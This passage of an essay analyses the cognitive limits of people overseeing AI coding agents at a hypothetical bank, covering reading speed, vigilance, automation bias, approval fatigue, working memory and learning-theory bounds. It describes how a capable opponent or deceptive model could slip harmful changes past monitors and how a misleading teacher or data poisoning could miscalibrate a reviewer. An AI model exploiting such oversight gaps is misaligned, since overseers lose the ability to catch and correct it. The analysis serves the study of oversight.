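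The reading figure is probably too high for most people. Zheng and Meister derive it from eye movements. The eye rests on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers 7 to 9 letters, which gives 28 to 45 characters a second, or 28 to 45 bits at one bit per character. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At five letters and a space per word, the average is about 24 characters, or 24 bits, a second. At the 4 bits a word used for conversation, it would be about 16 bits a second.

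Many textbooks give a reading speed of 300 words a minute, partly because early researchers timed students on short, easy passages. Speed-reading courses promise far more, but readers lose much of the meaning above 1,000 words a minute. *A Lingering Question Addressed* found that people's reading rate is very close to the rate at which they listen most efficiently, so listening doesn't avoid the limit.

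### The objection from movement

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit of 10 bits per second holds for deliberate thought but not for the whole nervous system. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary of their published comment, the figure leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. For example, a person who trips on a kerb adjusts dozens of muscles before noticing the fall. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting such signals would produce "a vastly higher bit rate", but called the argument for the 10-bit limit "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

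Auditing is mostly a conscious task. The reviewer has to compare what a change does with what it ought to do and be able to explain why she rejected it. The objection is no evidence that she could do this at the speed of her reflexes. It is evidence that the brain has fast pathways, and a well-designed display might use them to direct her attention to the right place. A faster connection to the brain would not by itself speed up the conscious part of the task, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never bypass that limit.

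### The reviewer's working day

Suppose each of the agents' 10,000 daily changes comes with a short explanation, and that code and explanation together run to 750 words. The agents then produce 7.5 million words a day. If the reviewer could read all of it as fast as ordinary non-fiction, which is generous for code, she would need

7,500,000 ÷ 238 ≈ 31,500 minutes ≈ 525 hours

In eight hours she could read 152 of the 10,000 changes, or about 1.5 per cent. If she divided the day equally among all of them, she would have less than three seconds for each, enough to read eleven words.

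She might read faster by reading less carefully. The psychologist Ronald Carver proposed that readers have five speeds, like the gears of a car, from memorising at 138 words a minute to scanning for particular words at 650. Brysbaert finds no evidence for separate gears, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it, but Carver's figures give an idea of how fast people can read for each purpose.

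| Purpose | Words a minute | Hours for one day's output | Eight-hour readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 192 | 24 |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 278 | 35 |
| Ordinary reading (Brysbaert's average) | 238 | 525 | 66 |
| Learning for a test | 200 | 625 | 78 |
| Memorising | 138 | 906 | 113 |

Even scanning is far too slow for one person. A large bank could afford 66 readers and might consider them worth the cost for software that moves its customers' money, but they would have time for only the changes and their short explanations. If each change also came with 20,000 tokens of written reasoning, or about 15,000 words, reading it would take another 10,500 hours a day and about 1,300 more people. The bank would also have to double its number of readers each time the agents doubled their output.

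### Reading and judging

Judging a change takes more than reading it. Some old reading tests give an idea of the difference because they measured a simple form of error detection, asking students to find a word that spoiled the sense of each paragraph. Brysbaert reports that undergraduates managed about 309 words a minute on easy passages and 212 on a test with college-level passages. On another test, students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The tests with lower rates also lasted longer, so difficulty may not explain the whole drop. At 130 words a minute, it would take 120 people to get through the agents' daily output, and a misplaced word is much easier to find than a flaw that appears only when two parts of a program interact.

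The number of bits in a text is a poor guide to how long it should take to judge. Bergey and DeDeo give the example of a teacher telling a student who did badly in an exam that the grade is an F. The "F" is almost completely predictable, so it carries hardly any information, but many teachers would hesitate and check before saying it because a mistake would be serious. Similarly, a code reviewer may need to spend the most time on the line that looks most ordinary.

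A decision takes very few bits to communicate. If one change in a thousand is harmful, the reviewer could receive the 114 bits that settle a day's decisions in under 12 seconds, provided someone else had already worked out the answers. When she has to work them out herself, she spends about three minutes reading each change and gains at most 0.011 bits on average, about 0.00006 bits per second. How slowly she receives information therefore matters much less than the work of turning 7.5 million words into a short list of harmful changes. If a machine does that work, she needs very little bandwidth, but she has to know whether the list is right.

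### Attention over hours

Many of the rates in the table come from contests or laboratory tests in which every item called for a response, whereas an overseer works for hours and nearly everything she sees is fine. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, studied this kind of monitoring because wartime radar operators were missing submarines. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps. They were asked to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The jumps were easy to see, so the decline came from failing attention.

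People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Harmful changes at the bank are ten times rarer still, at one in a thousand. Reviewing code differs from searching pictures, and a reviewer may be more careful than a volunteer, but suppose she also missed 30 per cent and never raised a false alarm. Each of her judgements would then carry about 0.0075 bits of information instead of 0.0114, a third less, and three of the day's ten harmful changes would go live even if she had time to read everything.

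The natural remedy is a second machine that flags suspicious changes. This introduces automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to monitor. Some also had a computer aid that usually alerted them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though the gauges showed it was wrong and they knew the gauges were accurate.

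Those participants were students, but wrong advice can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. With correct suggestions, the least and most experienced groups both classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. With wrong suggestions, the least experienced group fell to 20 per cent and the most experienced to 46 per cent. Even the most experienced radiologists did much worse in the cases where a hospital would need them to catch the system's mistakes.

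Adding a second person does not obviously solve the problem. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss what an automated aid missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Training that warned people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but not less likely to miss what the aid missed. This matters for the bank because a capable opponent would try to make harmful changes that the second machine fails to flag.

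### Supervising agents

AI agents add another difficulty because they repeatedly ask for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the result as approval fatigue, in which users approve so many requests that they stop looking closely at them. The person judging each request is usually also trying to get a job done with the agent, and refusing makes the job take longer. To judge properly, that person must keep track of the agent's plan, what it has already done and what might go wrong next, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it.

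Approval fatigue can reduce an overseer's information rate to zero. If a reviewer approves every change, the entropy of her actions, H(A), is zero, and her approvals carry no information about the changes. A log of 10,000 such approvals would look like diligent oversight, but they would provide no more control than automatic approval.

Even experienced people take shortcuts before they reach that point. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found developers supervising coding agents treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of time and are usually right, but they fail when the plan omits something or the tests miss a fault, and the bank employs a reviewer to catch those cases. Developers also report feeling distant from the code they review and finding it hard to fix even simple faults.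 Engineers call this a loss of situation awareness, meaning that a person no longer has an up-to-date grasp of what a system is doing. It is separate from the gradual loss of skill that long use of automation may cause. Some of this evidence consists of developers' own accounts, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is. The older experiments found the same problems without relying on self-reports, which is a reason to take the accounts seriously.

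Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, training in the signs of fatigue, and rotating people before their attention fails. If reviewers alternated half an hour of reading with half an hour of other work, the bank would need 132 of them instead of 66. It would need fewer if they received fewer, better-chosen requests, but someone or something would have to choose those requests.

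An organisation can also divide oversight by time scale. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who check individual outputs as they appear from people who study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and have it redesigned or retrained. The slower group can work from summaries and look for patterns that no single change would reveal. This suits faults that recur and do limited damage each time. It does not protect against a single change that empties accounts within the hour, so someone has to recognise such a change before it goes live. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it and whether the available intervention works. More reviewing time and better-rested reviewers do little if the reviewers cannot tell a fault from ordinary code.

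## How many distinctions a person can hold and use

A reviewer's ability to tell a fault from ordinary code depends on her repertoire of distinctions. Estimates of the size of this repertoire differ enormously because psychologists have measured several different capacities. Most people can identify about six musical tones by ear, keep about four things in mind at once and recognise tens of thousands of words. The psychologist George Miller made the number seven famous in a 1956 article on tones and short-term memory. He suspected that the two limits were both near seven only by coincidence, and later work has mostly supported him.

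### Identifying one thing on its own

In a test of absolute judgement, a person has to name each stimulus without another to compare it with. The psychologist Irwin Pollack gave listeners this test using tones of different pitch. They never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four and often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones he used, their answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, enough to sort tones into six classes. Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitches barely helped. Someone who could tell five high tones apart, and also five low ones, still made mistakes when all ten came in one series.

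Other senses gave similar results, and people did better when several properties varied at once.

| What people judged | Bits | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of water | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness of a tone | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.5 | 6 |
| Pitch and loudness together | 3.1 | 9 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | 10 |
| Position of a dot in a square | 4.6 | 24 |
| Six properties of a tone together | 7.2 | 150 |

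The last row comes from Pollack and Ficks. Their tones varied in pitch, loudness, duration, location, rate of interruption and the share of time the sound was on. Each property had five values, which made 5⁶ = 15,625 tones. Five values can carry 2.3 bits, but the listeners managed only 1.2 bits per property, little better than a yes-or-no judgement on each. People judge each property more crudely when they attend to more of them.

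An overseer can usually get round this limit. If a monitoring tool used the brightness of a square to show how suspicious each change was, the reviewer could use about five levels. If it printed a score instead, she could read any number exactly, but the extra precision would help only if she knew what to do differently at 73 than at 70. She can also put the old and new versions of a program side by side and compare them, instead of making an absolute judgement of one.

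### Holding things in mind

A person comparing two versions of a program needs working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Working memory holds a limited number of items, and that number doesn't depend much on how many bits each item carries. After one hearing, people can repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits, or about five short words drawn from a set of 1,000, which carry about 50 bits. Miller called such items chunks.

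The psychologist Nelson Cowan later reduced the estimate from seven chunks to about four. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates the difference with seven unrelated digits, 9 1 7 0 3 1 2, and four familiar groups, 911 007 101 123. People seem to manage seven digits partly because they group them and repeat them silently. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) recount in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* that when experimenters prevented silent repetition, people recalled about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a learned pair. The number varies with the material, from about eight digits down to one or two drawings of shaded cubes. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a continuing debate about how to define the limited resource, though nobody in this debate proposes that people can hold thirty things at once.

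Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan also tested whether people can hold more when the material is mixed, as it usually is at work. They showed 61 volunteers short series of colours, shapes, symbols and grid positions, and asked them to reproduce each series in order. After a correction for guessing, volunteers who saw three items recalled 2.6. Those who saw three of each kind, twelve in all, recalled 4.6, so their memory was still limited when the material was mixed.

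People can remember a set of items but lose track of which belongs where. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word from each list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. A reviewer could likewise remember that a change involves a daily limit, a currency table and a retry timer, but connect the limit to the wrong type of account.

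### Four variables at once

To understand a change, the reviewer often has to see how several variables interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the others. If a delay harms large payments more than small ones, delay and size interact. If that difference in harm is greater for foreign transfers, three variables interact. If it is greater for foreign transfers only at the end of the month, four do, and she could miss the problem by examining any three of them.

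In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can handle. Each problem showed a bar chart on an everyday topic, such as which cakes people prefer, and participants had to choose the description that fitted it. The 30 participants were academics and graduate students who were used to reading this kind of data. The researchers compared one three-way problem with two two-way problems that had the same total number of bars, to separate the effect of complexity from that of quantity. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three variables to four, and with five the participants did no better than chance.

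Their confidence also fell as the problems grew more complex (University of Queensland, 2005), so people may have some sense of when a problem is too complex for them. But they may realise it too late. Halford had warned that people often recognise overload only afterwards, even when they have all the knowledge the task requires (University of Queensland, 1998).

A study of 30 people reading charts can't establish a universal limit, and this one used problems chosen to be hard to split into parts. With paper, a reviewer could list all 32 combinations of five yes-or-no variables and check each in turn, reaching the right answer without holding the whole pattern in mind. But each additional variable doubles the list, and with 20 variables it has more than a million rows. The limit therefore matters most for faults that depend on many conditions at once and that nobody has found a way to simplify.

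### Chunking

People stretch working memory by chunking, which means treating a familiar group as one item. Take 18 binary digits:

110010111001100011

Hardly anyone can repeat the binary string 110010111001100011 after one look, but a person who has learned octal code can. She splits the string into groups of three and replaces each group with its one-digit name: 110 becomes 6, 010 becomes 2, 111 becomes 7, 001 becomes 1, 100 becomes 4 and 011 becomes 3. She remembers 627143 and converts each digit back when asked for the original. The psychologist Sidney Smith drilled himself in such codes. He could repeat 12 octal digits, and therefore 36 binary ones, and with longer groups he reached about 40 binary digits.

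Chunking puts more into each slot without adding slots.

| What each slot holds | Bits per slot | Bits in four slots |
|---|---|---|
| A binary digit | 1 | 4 |
| An octal digit | 3 | 12 |
| One of 1,000 words | 10 | 40 |
| One of 42,000 words | 15.4 | 61 |

The extra information comes from long-term memory, where the person must already have stored the code. *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* (Huang and Awh, 2018) proposes that a slot holds only a label. Someone who remembers "fbicbsibmirs" as FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS holds four labels in mind and must retrieve the letters when she needs them.

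This lookup takes time. Huang and Awh showed people eight letters for 0.4 seconds and then asked which letter had been in a given place. People retained about six letters when they formed the words GO, HI, BY and ME, and four when the same letters were scrambled. But they took 1.47 seconds to answer with the words, compared with 1.30 with the scrambled letters. In a further experiment, familiar pairs let people retain 1.7 more items when they had 2.5 seconds to answer, but only 0.2 more when they had 0.875 seconds.

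A reviewer who thinks of forty lines of code as "the usual retry loop" has three slots of working memory left for other things, but she stops attending to the individual lines. If one of them differs from the usual loop, she will notice only if she unpacks the chunk, and she has little reason to do that when she is in a hurry and thinks she recognises the code.

Practice lets strong chess players remember far more pieces than beginners after looking at a position from a real game for a few seconds. Yet in *Chunks in expert memory*, players usually recalled no more than three chunks. Experts use bigger chunks, and *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* reports that their large advantage does not carry over to randomly arranged pieces.

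The usual estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 such patterns, though the original calculation allowed anything from 10,000 to 100,000. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 50,000 too high, because players would need far fewer chunks if each one covered a pattern in either colour and anywhere on the board. *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) tested this by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. A mirror image keeps every attack and defence between pieces, so players with general chunks should have remembered it as well as the original, but they remembered it less well. A computer model that stored patterns with their exact locations also did worse, recalling 65 per cent of the pieces in normal positions and 53 per cent when left and right were swapped. Gobet and Simon concluded that the estimate of 50,000 was about right, although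 players may store some general patterns as well.

If expertise consists largely of specific patterns, it may not transfer far. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes research in which players did much better in positions from openings they specialised in, so that a grandmaster in unfamiliar positions would play only like a master. The reviewer built her chunks by reading code that people wrote, and they will help her as long as the agents write the same way. If the agents adopt designs of their own, the bank will need her expertise most, but she may lose much of her advantage over a beginner.

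### The words people know

Vocabulary is the best-measured part of long-term memory. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) tested more than 220,000 people online. Each saw 67 real words and 33 invented ones, ticked the words they knew and lost marks for ticking invented ones. An average 20-year-old speaker of American English knows 42,000 words, counting "payment" and "payments" as one. These belong to only 11,100 families of related words, such as "help", "helpless" and "helplessly". Between the ages of 20 and 60, people learn about 6,000 more words, or one every two days.

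A person's repertoire includes only the distinctions they can act on. A code reviewer who has heard of a "race condition" but couldn't spot one does not have that distinction in her repertoire. Brysbaert and colleagues compare two earlier vocabulary studies that used the same dictionary sample. In one, graduates ticked the words they knew, which gave an estimate of 17,200 basic words. In the other, students had to supply a synonym or an explanation, and the estimate was 9,800. The difference between the tests may not account for the whole gap, because the groups also differed. The second test comes closer to measuring repertoire, since a person can tick a word knowing only that it exists.

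### What a label costs

Even so, she has more than enough words to name everything researchers have found in a model. Choosing one of 42,000 words takes

log₂ 42,000 ≈ 15.4 bits

and the number of two-word labels, ignoring word order, is

42,000 × 41,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 882 million

That is more than 70 labels for each of the roughly 12 million features that Anthropic's largest published autoencoder uses. A two-word label takes half a second to read at ordinary speed.

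Learning what a label refers to takes much more information than learning the label itself. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated that an English speaker stores about 10 bits for the form of each word and about 300 for its meaning. They treated a meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space and found that locating it took roughly one bit per dimension. For a lower bound, they imagined a child born with all 40,000 concepts who only had to match words to them, which would take about 15 bits per word. By these estimates, learning a new concept takes about 20 times as much information as learning a name for an existing one.

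At 300 bits each, 12 million features would come to 3.6 billion bits. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that children acquire language at about 1,900 bits a day, and learning all the features at that rate would take more than 5,000 years. This is only an illustration, because many features stand for things people already understand and others nearly duplicate one another. But learning just one per cent of them from scratch would still take about 52 years. The time needed also depends on how many examples each concept requires, which the estimate in bits leaves out.

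A list of labels also does not explain how the labelled features interact. If 300 features are active on one token, they form 44,850 pairs and about 331 million groups of four. Most of these combinations probably have no effect worth knowing about, but someone has to find the ones that do, and a person can relate only about four variables at once.

### Sharing the work of knowing

No single person needs the whole repertoire. As Xie and Alanwar recount, the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1975 that speakers who can't tell an elm from a beech still use the word "elm" correctly, because their community has experts who can tell the difference. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. According to *Avoiding Conflict*, this division follows from the division of other kinds of work, since people know most about the words they need for their jobs.

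The bank could organise its reviewers in the same way. If each of 66 reviewers learned 500 kinds of fault that no colleague knew, the group could recognise 33,000. Choosing which of the 66 should see a change takes only about 6 bits, far fewer than finding the fault. But whoever chooses must know enough about every specialty to see which one applies. A person who has never heard of elm disease has no reason to call a botanist, and a fault that looks routine may never reach the reviewer who would have recognised it.

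Faults that cross specialties are even harder to catch. Suppose the bank pays a customer twice only when a foreign transfer fails, the software retries it and a public holiday falls in between. The currency, networking and calendar specialists could each check their own part and correctly find nothing wrong with it. With 66 specialists there are 45,760 possible groups of three, so the bank can't hold a meeting for each. Engineers reduce the problem by building software from parts that affect one another only in a few specified ways. This helps as long as the agents keep to those boundaries.

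Even when specialists do meet, they may not mean the same things by the same words. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People who got the same question twice gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so they were not guessing, but two different people agreed only about half the time. The researchers estimated that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 measurably different meanings across the population. Participants were mostly unaware of this and expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody shared.

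People who disagree about what a finch resembles can still point to the same bird, so these differences may do little harm in ordinary conversation. In a second experiment, people nearly all agreed that seals are slippery but split over whether they are graceful. Similarly, reviewers would probably agree on whether a change writes to customers' accounts but disagree on whether it is suspicious. The bank could define "suspicious" more precisely, for example as any change that touches accounts not named in the request. But it would first have to discover that its reviewers disagreed, and the reviewers have little reason to suspect that they do.

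Putnam's arrangement also needs at least one expert. People can talk about elms without being able to recognise them because some botanist can check the tree. If an AI system relies on a distinction that nobody has learned, none of the bank's reviewers can check it, however many there are. The bank would have to either let the system apply the distinction unchecked or find someone who can learn it.

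## What makes a machine concept learnable by a person

A machine concept is a property that a model computes and uses, whether or not people have a name for it. Suppose the bank's agents hold back certain payments because of a property that engineers have no word for. A reviewer has learned the concept when she can predict which new payments have the property. Remembering the payments she studied isn't enough, nor is knowing that a colleague calls the property "irregular settlement".

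*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) uses a definition of learning that allows some error. The learner sees random examples, each with the correct answer, and then classifies new cases from the same source. She can ignore cases that almost never come up, because they hardly affect her error rate. In oversight, an opponent who can choose the cases could exploit this by choosing the ones she ignored.

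### How many examples are enough

A standard result gives a number of examples that is always enough. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes from Princeton, state it as

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples, H is the hypothesis space (the set of rules the learner will consider), and |H| is the number of rules in it. The share of new cases she may get wrong is ε, and δ is the chance that an unlucky set of examples leaves her with a rule that does worse. If the true concept is in H, she can pick any rule that fits all m examples.

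The proof starts with a bad rule, meaning one that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. Such a rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one bad rule in H fits them all is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

Suppose it takes 100 bits to pick out one rule in H, so that |H| = 2¹⁰⁰, and let ε and δ both be 0.05. Then

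m ≥ 20 × (69.3 + 3.0) ≈ 1,450

At two minutes per example, the reviewer needs about 48 hours, or six working days. With a million-bit space she needs 13.9 million examples, which would take about 230 years of full-time work.

If payments have 20 yes-or-no properties, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and a rule can include or exclude each one. That makes about 2 to the power of a million possible rules, or about a million bits. The reviewer can't infer anything about one combination from another, so she has to see nearly all of them. But if she knows that the concept is a simple checklist, such as "foreign, retried and not on a weekday", each property is required, forbidden or irrelevant. That leaves 3²⁰ rules, or about 32 bits, and 500 examples are enough.

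| Hypothesis space | Allowed error | Examples | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists of 20 properties (32 bits) | 5% | 500 | 17 hours |
| 100 bits | 5% | 1,450 | 48 hours |
| 100 bits | 0.1% | 72,300 | 2,400 hours |
| 1 million bits | 5% | 13.9 million | 462,000 hours |

Prior knowledge matters most because it can shrink H from a million bits to a few dozen. Extra diligence can't make up for a lack of it, since the answer to each example gives the reviewer at most one bit. But the guarantee holds only if her prior knowledge is right. If the agents' concept is not a checklist, she may find no checklist that fits, or one that fits her examples by luck and fails later. She judges which rules are plausible from the concepts people use, so she may exclude the one the agents use.

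Greater accuracy also requires many more examples. Reducing ε a thousandfold multiplies the number by a thousand, whereas reducing δ by the same factor adds only about 140 examples to the 100-bit case. An overall error of 5 per cent is useless for finding harmful changes that occur once in a thousand, because approving everything would give an error of only 0.1 per cent. Kearns and Valiant avoid this by measuring the error separately on cases that have the property and cases that lack it. With 5 per cent error on each, the reviewer would catch 95 per cent of the harmful changes but also reject about 500 harmless ones a day.

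These figures are upper limits. A learner often needs far fewer examples, especially when many of the rules in H give nearly the same answers.

### Choosing the examples

The reviewer can also save time by looking at well-chosen examples. Suppose the agents hold back any payment whose risk score, from 1 to 1,024, reaches a threshold. In a similar case, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) calculate in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* that a learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to locate the threshold to within 0.1 per cent of the scale. If the reviewer can choose which scores to ask about, she can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, so ten questions are enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

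A teacher who knows that the threshold is 700 can teach it with two examples, a payment with a score of 699 that went through and one with a score of 700 that did not. Two would be enough even on a scale with a million positions. The two answers carry at most two bits, and the rest of the information comes from the teacher's choice of examples. This works only because the pupil already knows that there is a single threshold. Otherwise, she would learn nothing from the two examples about the other 1,022 scores.

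People get some of these savings, but not all. In *Human Active Learning*, Castro, Kalish and colleagues showed 33 students computer-drawn eggs that ranged from spiky to smooth. Spiky eggs usually hatched snakes and smooth ones birds, and the students had to find the shape at which the outcome changed. Some saw random eggs and others chose which eggs to hatch. When the outcomes were reliable, the students who chose their own eggs learned faster, but their error halved only about every 22 eggs. In theory, a good algorithm can halve it every two eggs or fewer. Eyesight may explain part of the gap, because the students could barely tell apart eggs that differed by 6 per cent of the scale. When 40 per cent of the outcomes were misleading, students who chose their own eggs had no advantage.

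Six other students watched a computer choose the eggs. They made the best guesses when many outcomes were misleading. But nearly all had noticed that the computer's choices closed in on the boundary, so they guessed a shape close to the latest egg. Castro and colleagues doubted that these students had learned the boundary. A bank that trained reviewers this way would have to test them on payments the teacher had not chosen.

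### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how many examples a good teacher needs. A teaching sequence for a concept is a list of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other concept in the class C. The teaching dimension of C is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever concept needs the longest one:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (min over τ in T(c) of |τ|)

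where T(c) is the set of teaching sequences for the concept c, and |τ| is the number of examples in the sequence τ. For thresholds it is two. The sequence has to work for every pupil who picks a rule that fits the examples. This prevents teacher and pupil from agreeing on a code, such as showing example number 417 to mean concept number 417.

Some simple classes of concepts are very hard to teach. Suppose a program has 1,000 modules, and either all of them are safe or exactly one is not. A teacher needs only one example to show that module 417 is unsafe, but needs all 1,000 to show that every module is safe, because any module left out might be the unsafe one. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this form to show that the teaching dimension can be as high as the number of concepts minus one. The same class is easy to learn approximately, since a reviewer who assumes that every module is safe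 is wrong about at most one in 1,000. But that one error could be serious, for example if the module lets a thief into customers' accounts.

A teacher can use fewer examples if the pupil has predictable preferences. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (Hernández-Orallo and Telle, 2018) analyses pupils who prefer simple concepts to complicated ones. A teacher who knows this can leave out examples that would only rule out complicated alternatives, and can teach a concept from an infinite class with a finite number of examples. Similarly, if the reviewer assumes modules are safe until she sees otherwise, a teacher can convey that they are all safe without showing her any examples.

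### Why the teacher has to know the pupil

A teacher who misjudges the pupil's preferences will teach the wrong thing. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a pupil has to learn a multiplier, the number that turns x into y, but leans towards zero. From one example the pupil estimates

xy / (x² + λ)

where λ is the strength of the bias. Suppose the true multiplier is 1 and λ is 1. The honest example, x = 1 and y = 1, leads the pupil to an estimate of ½. To get the pupil to 1, the teacher has to exaggerate and show y = 2. If λ is really 2, the pupil will still arrive at only ⅔.

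Human pupils have biases that are much harder to write down. A geologist teaching students to classify rocks needs a good idea of how they learn from samples to pick the most informative ones. *Becoming the Expert* (2015) describes a computer that taught people to classify images and improved its estimate of each pupil's ability during the lesson. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) that a language model should likewise learn what its user knows and misunderstands, so that it can teach them new concepts.

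But a teacher who knows the pupil this well can also mislead her. Zhu and colleagues treat data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples that a machine learns from, as a form of teaching. For instance, an attacker who knows how a spam filter adapts can send it emails that shift its threshold until certain spam gets through. A reviewer who learns a threshold from two examples is equally vulnerable, because a teacher who lies about them can put the threshold anywhere. A teacher could also mislead her without lying, by showing her only the safe modules. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach is less suitable for high-stakes situations in which the model may be deceptive.

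The reviewer can protect herself to some extent by testing what she has learned. Once she has settled on a rule, H contains only that rule, so ln|H| is zero and the bound falls to

(1/ε) ln(1/δ) = 20 × 3.0 = 60

If her rule is wrong on more than 5 per cent of payments, checking 60 random payments will reveal this with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Testing a rule is therefore much easier than finding it. But she needs the correct answers from someone other than the teacher, and she may have no such source if only the machine can recognise the property. The test is also weak against a teacher who planted an error in a rare case. To catch a rule that fails once in 100,000 payments, she would need to check about 300,000.

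### People and long rules

People seem to find short rules easier to learn. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested this with pictures of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number, with two options for each. Each invented species followed a logical rule, and Feldman measured the rule's complexity by counting the features in its shortest formula, including repeats. "Large and round, or large and not round" can be shortened to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and round, or small and not round" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4.

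Feldman tested all 41 types of rule that use three or four features and single out two, three or four amoebas from the rest. For 10 to 20 seconds, the 215 participants saw a screen showing every possible amoeba, with members of the species in the top half and the others below. They then classified the same amoebas one at a time. Accuracy fell as the rules became more complex, and people did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, complexity and group size explained about half the variation in the results.

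People had just seen every amoeba they had to classify, so the experiment did not test whether they could classify new ones. A short rule may have helped them mainly by giving them less to remember. Feldman also wrote that much of the variation remained unexplained, especially for rules with four features, and machine concepts may involve far more features.

The complexity values are not all correct either. No practical method is guaranteed to find the shortest formula, so Feldman used approximate ones. A central piece of evidence was a set of six rule types from 1961, whose order of difficulty seemed to match their complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 exactly. Feldman's formula for the third type was

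(not a, and not both b and c) or (a and not b and c)

which mentions six features. But

(not a and not c) or (not b and c)

picks out the same cases and mentions only four. The third type is therefore no more complex than the second, although people find it harder. The broad trend across the 41 types may well survive such corrections, but the exact match does not.

It is also unclear how far the finding extends. Chater (2000) called the result important in an accompanying commentary, *The logic of human learning*, but asked whether it would hold for concepts not built from yes-or-no features. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found a similar pattern for categories that people had to learn as regions of a two-dimensional space. But many everyday concepts have no crisp rule. People recognise a chair by its resemblance to typical chairs, and Feldman left open how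 to reconcile this with the measure of complexity.

The length of a rule depends on the vocabulary used to state it. A biologist with a word for amoebas that are "large and round, or small and not round" could state that rule with one term instead of four. Similarly, a property that is simple to describe using a model's own features may need a very long description using only what a reviewer can see. If Feldman's trend holds for such concepts, the reviewer will find the property hard to learn even though the model computes it easily.

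How easily people learn a concept also depends on how its parts connect. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (Lynn, Papadopoulos et al., 2019), people pressed keys in response to long sequences made from 15 patterns. In some sequences, each pattern was followed by one of four others with equal probability, so every step carried exactly two bits. People still reacted and learned faster when the patterns formed clusters than when the links between them were random. Two concepts could therefore contain the same amount of information and still differ in how easily people learn them.

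### Short rules that no efficient learner can find

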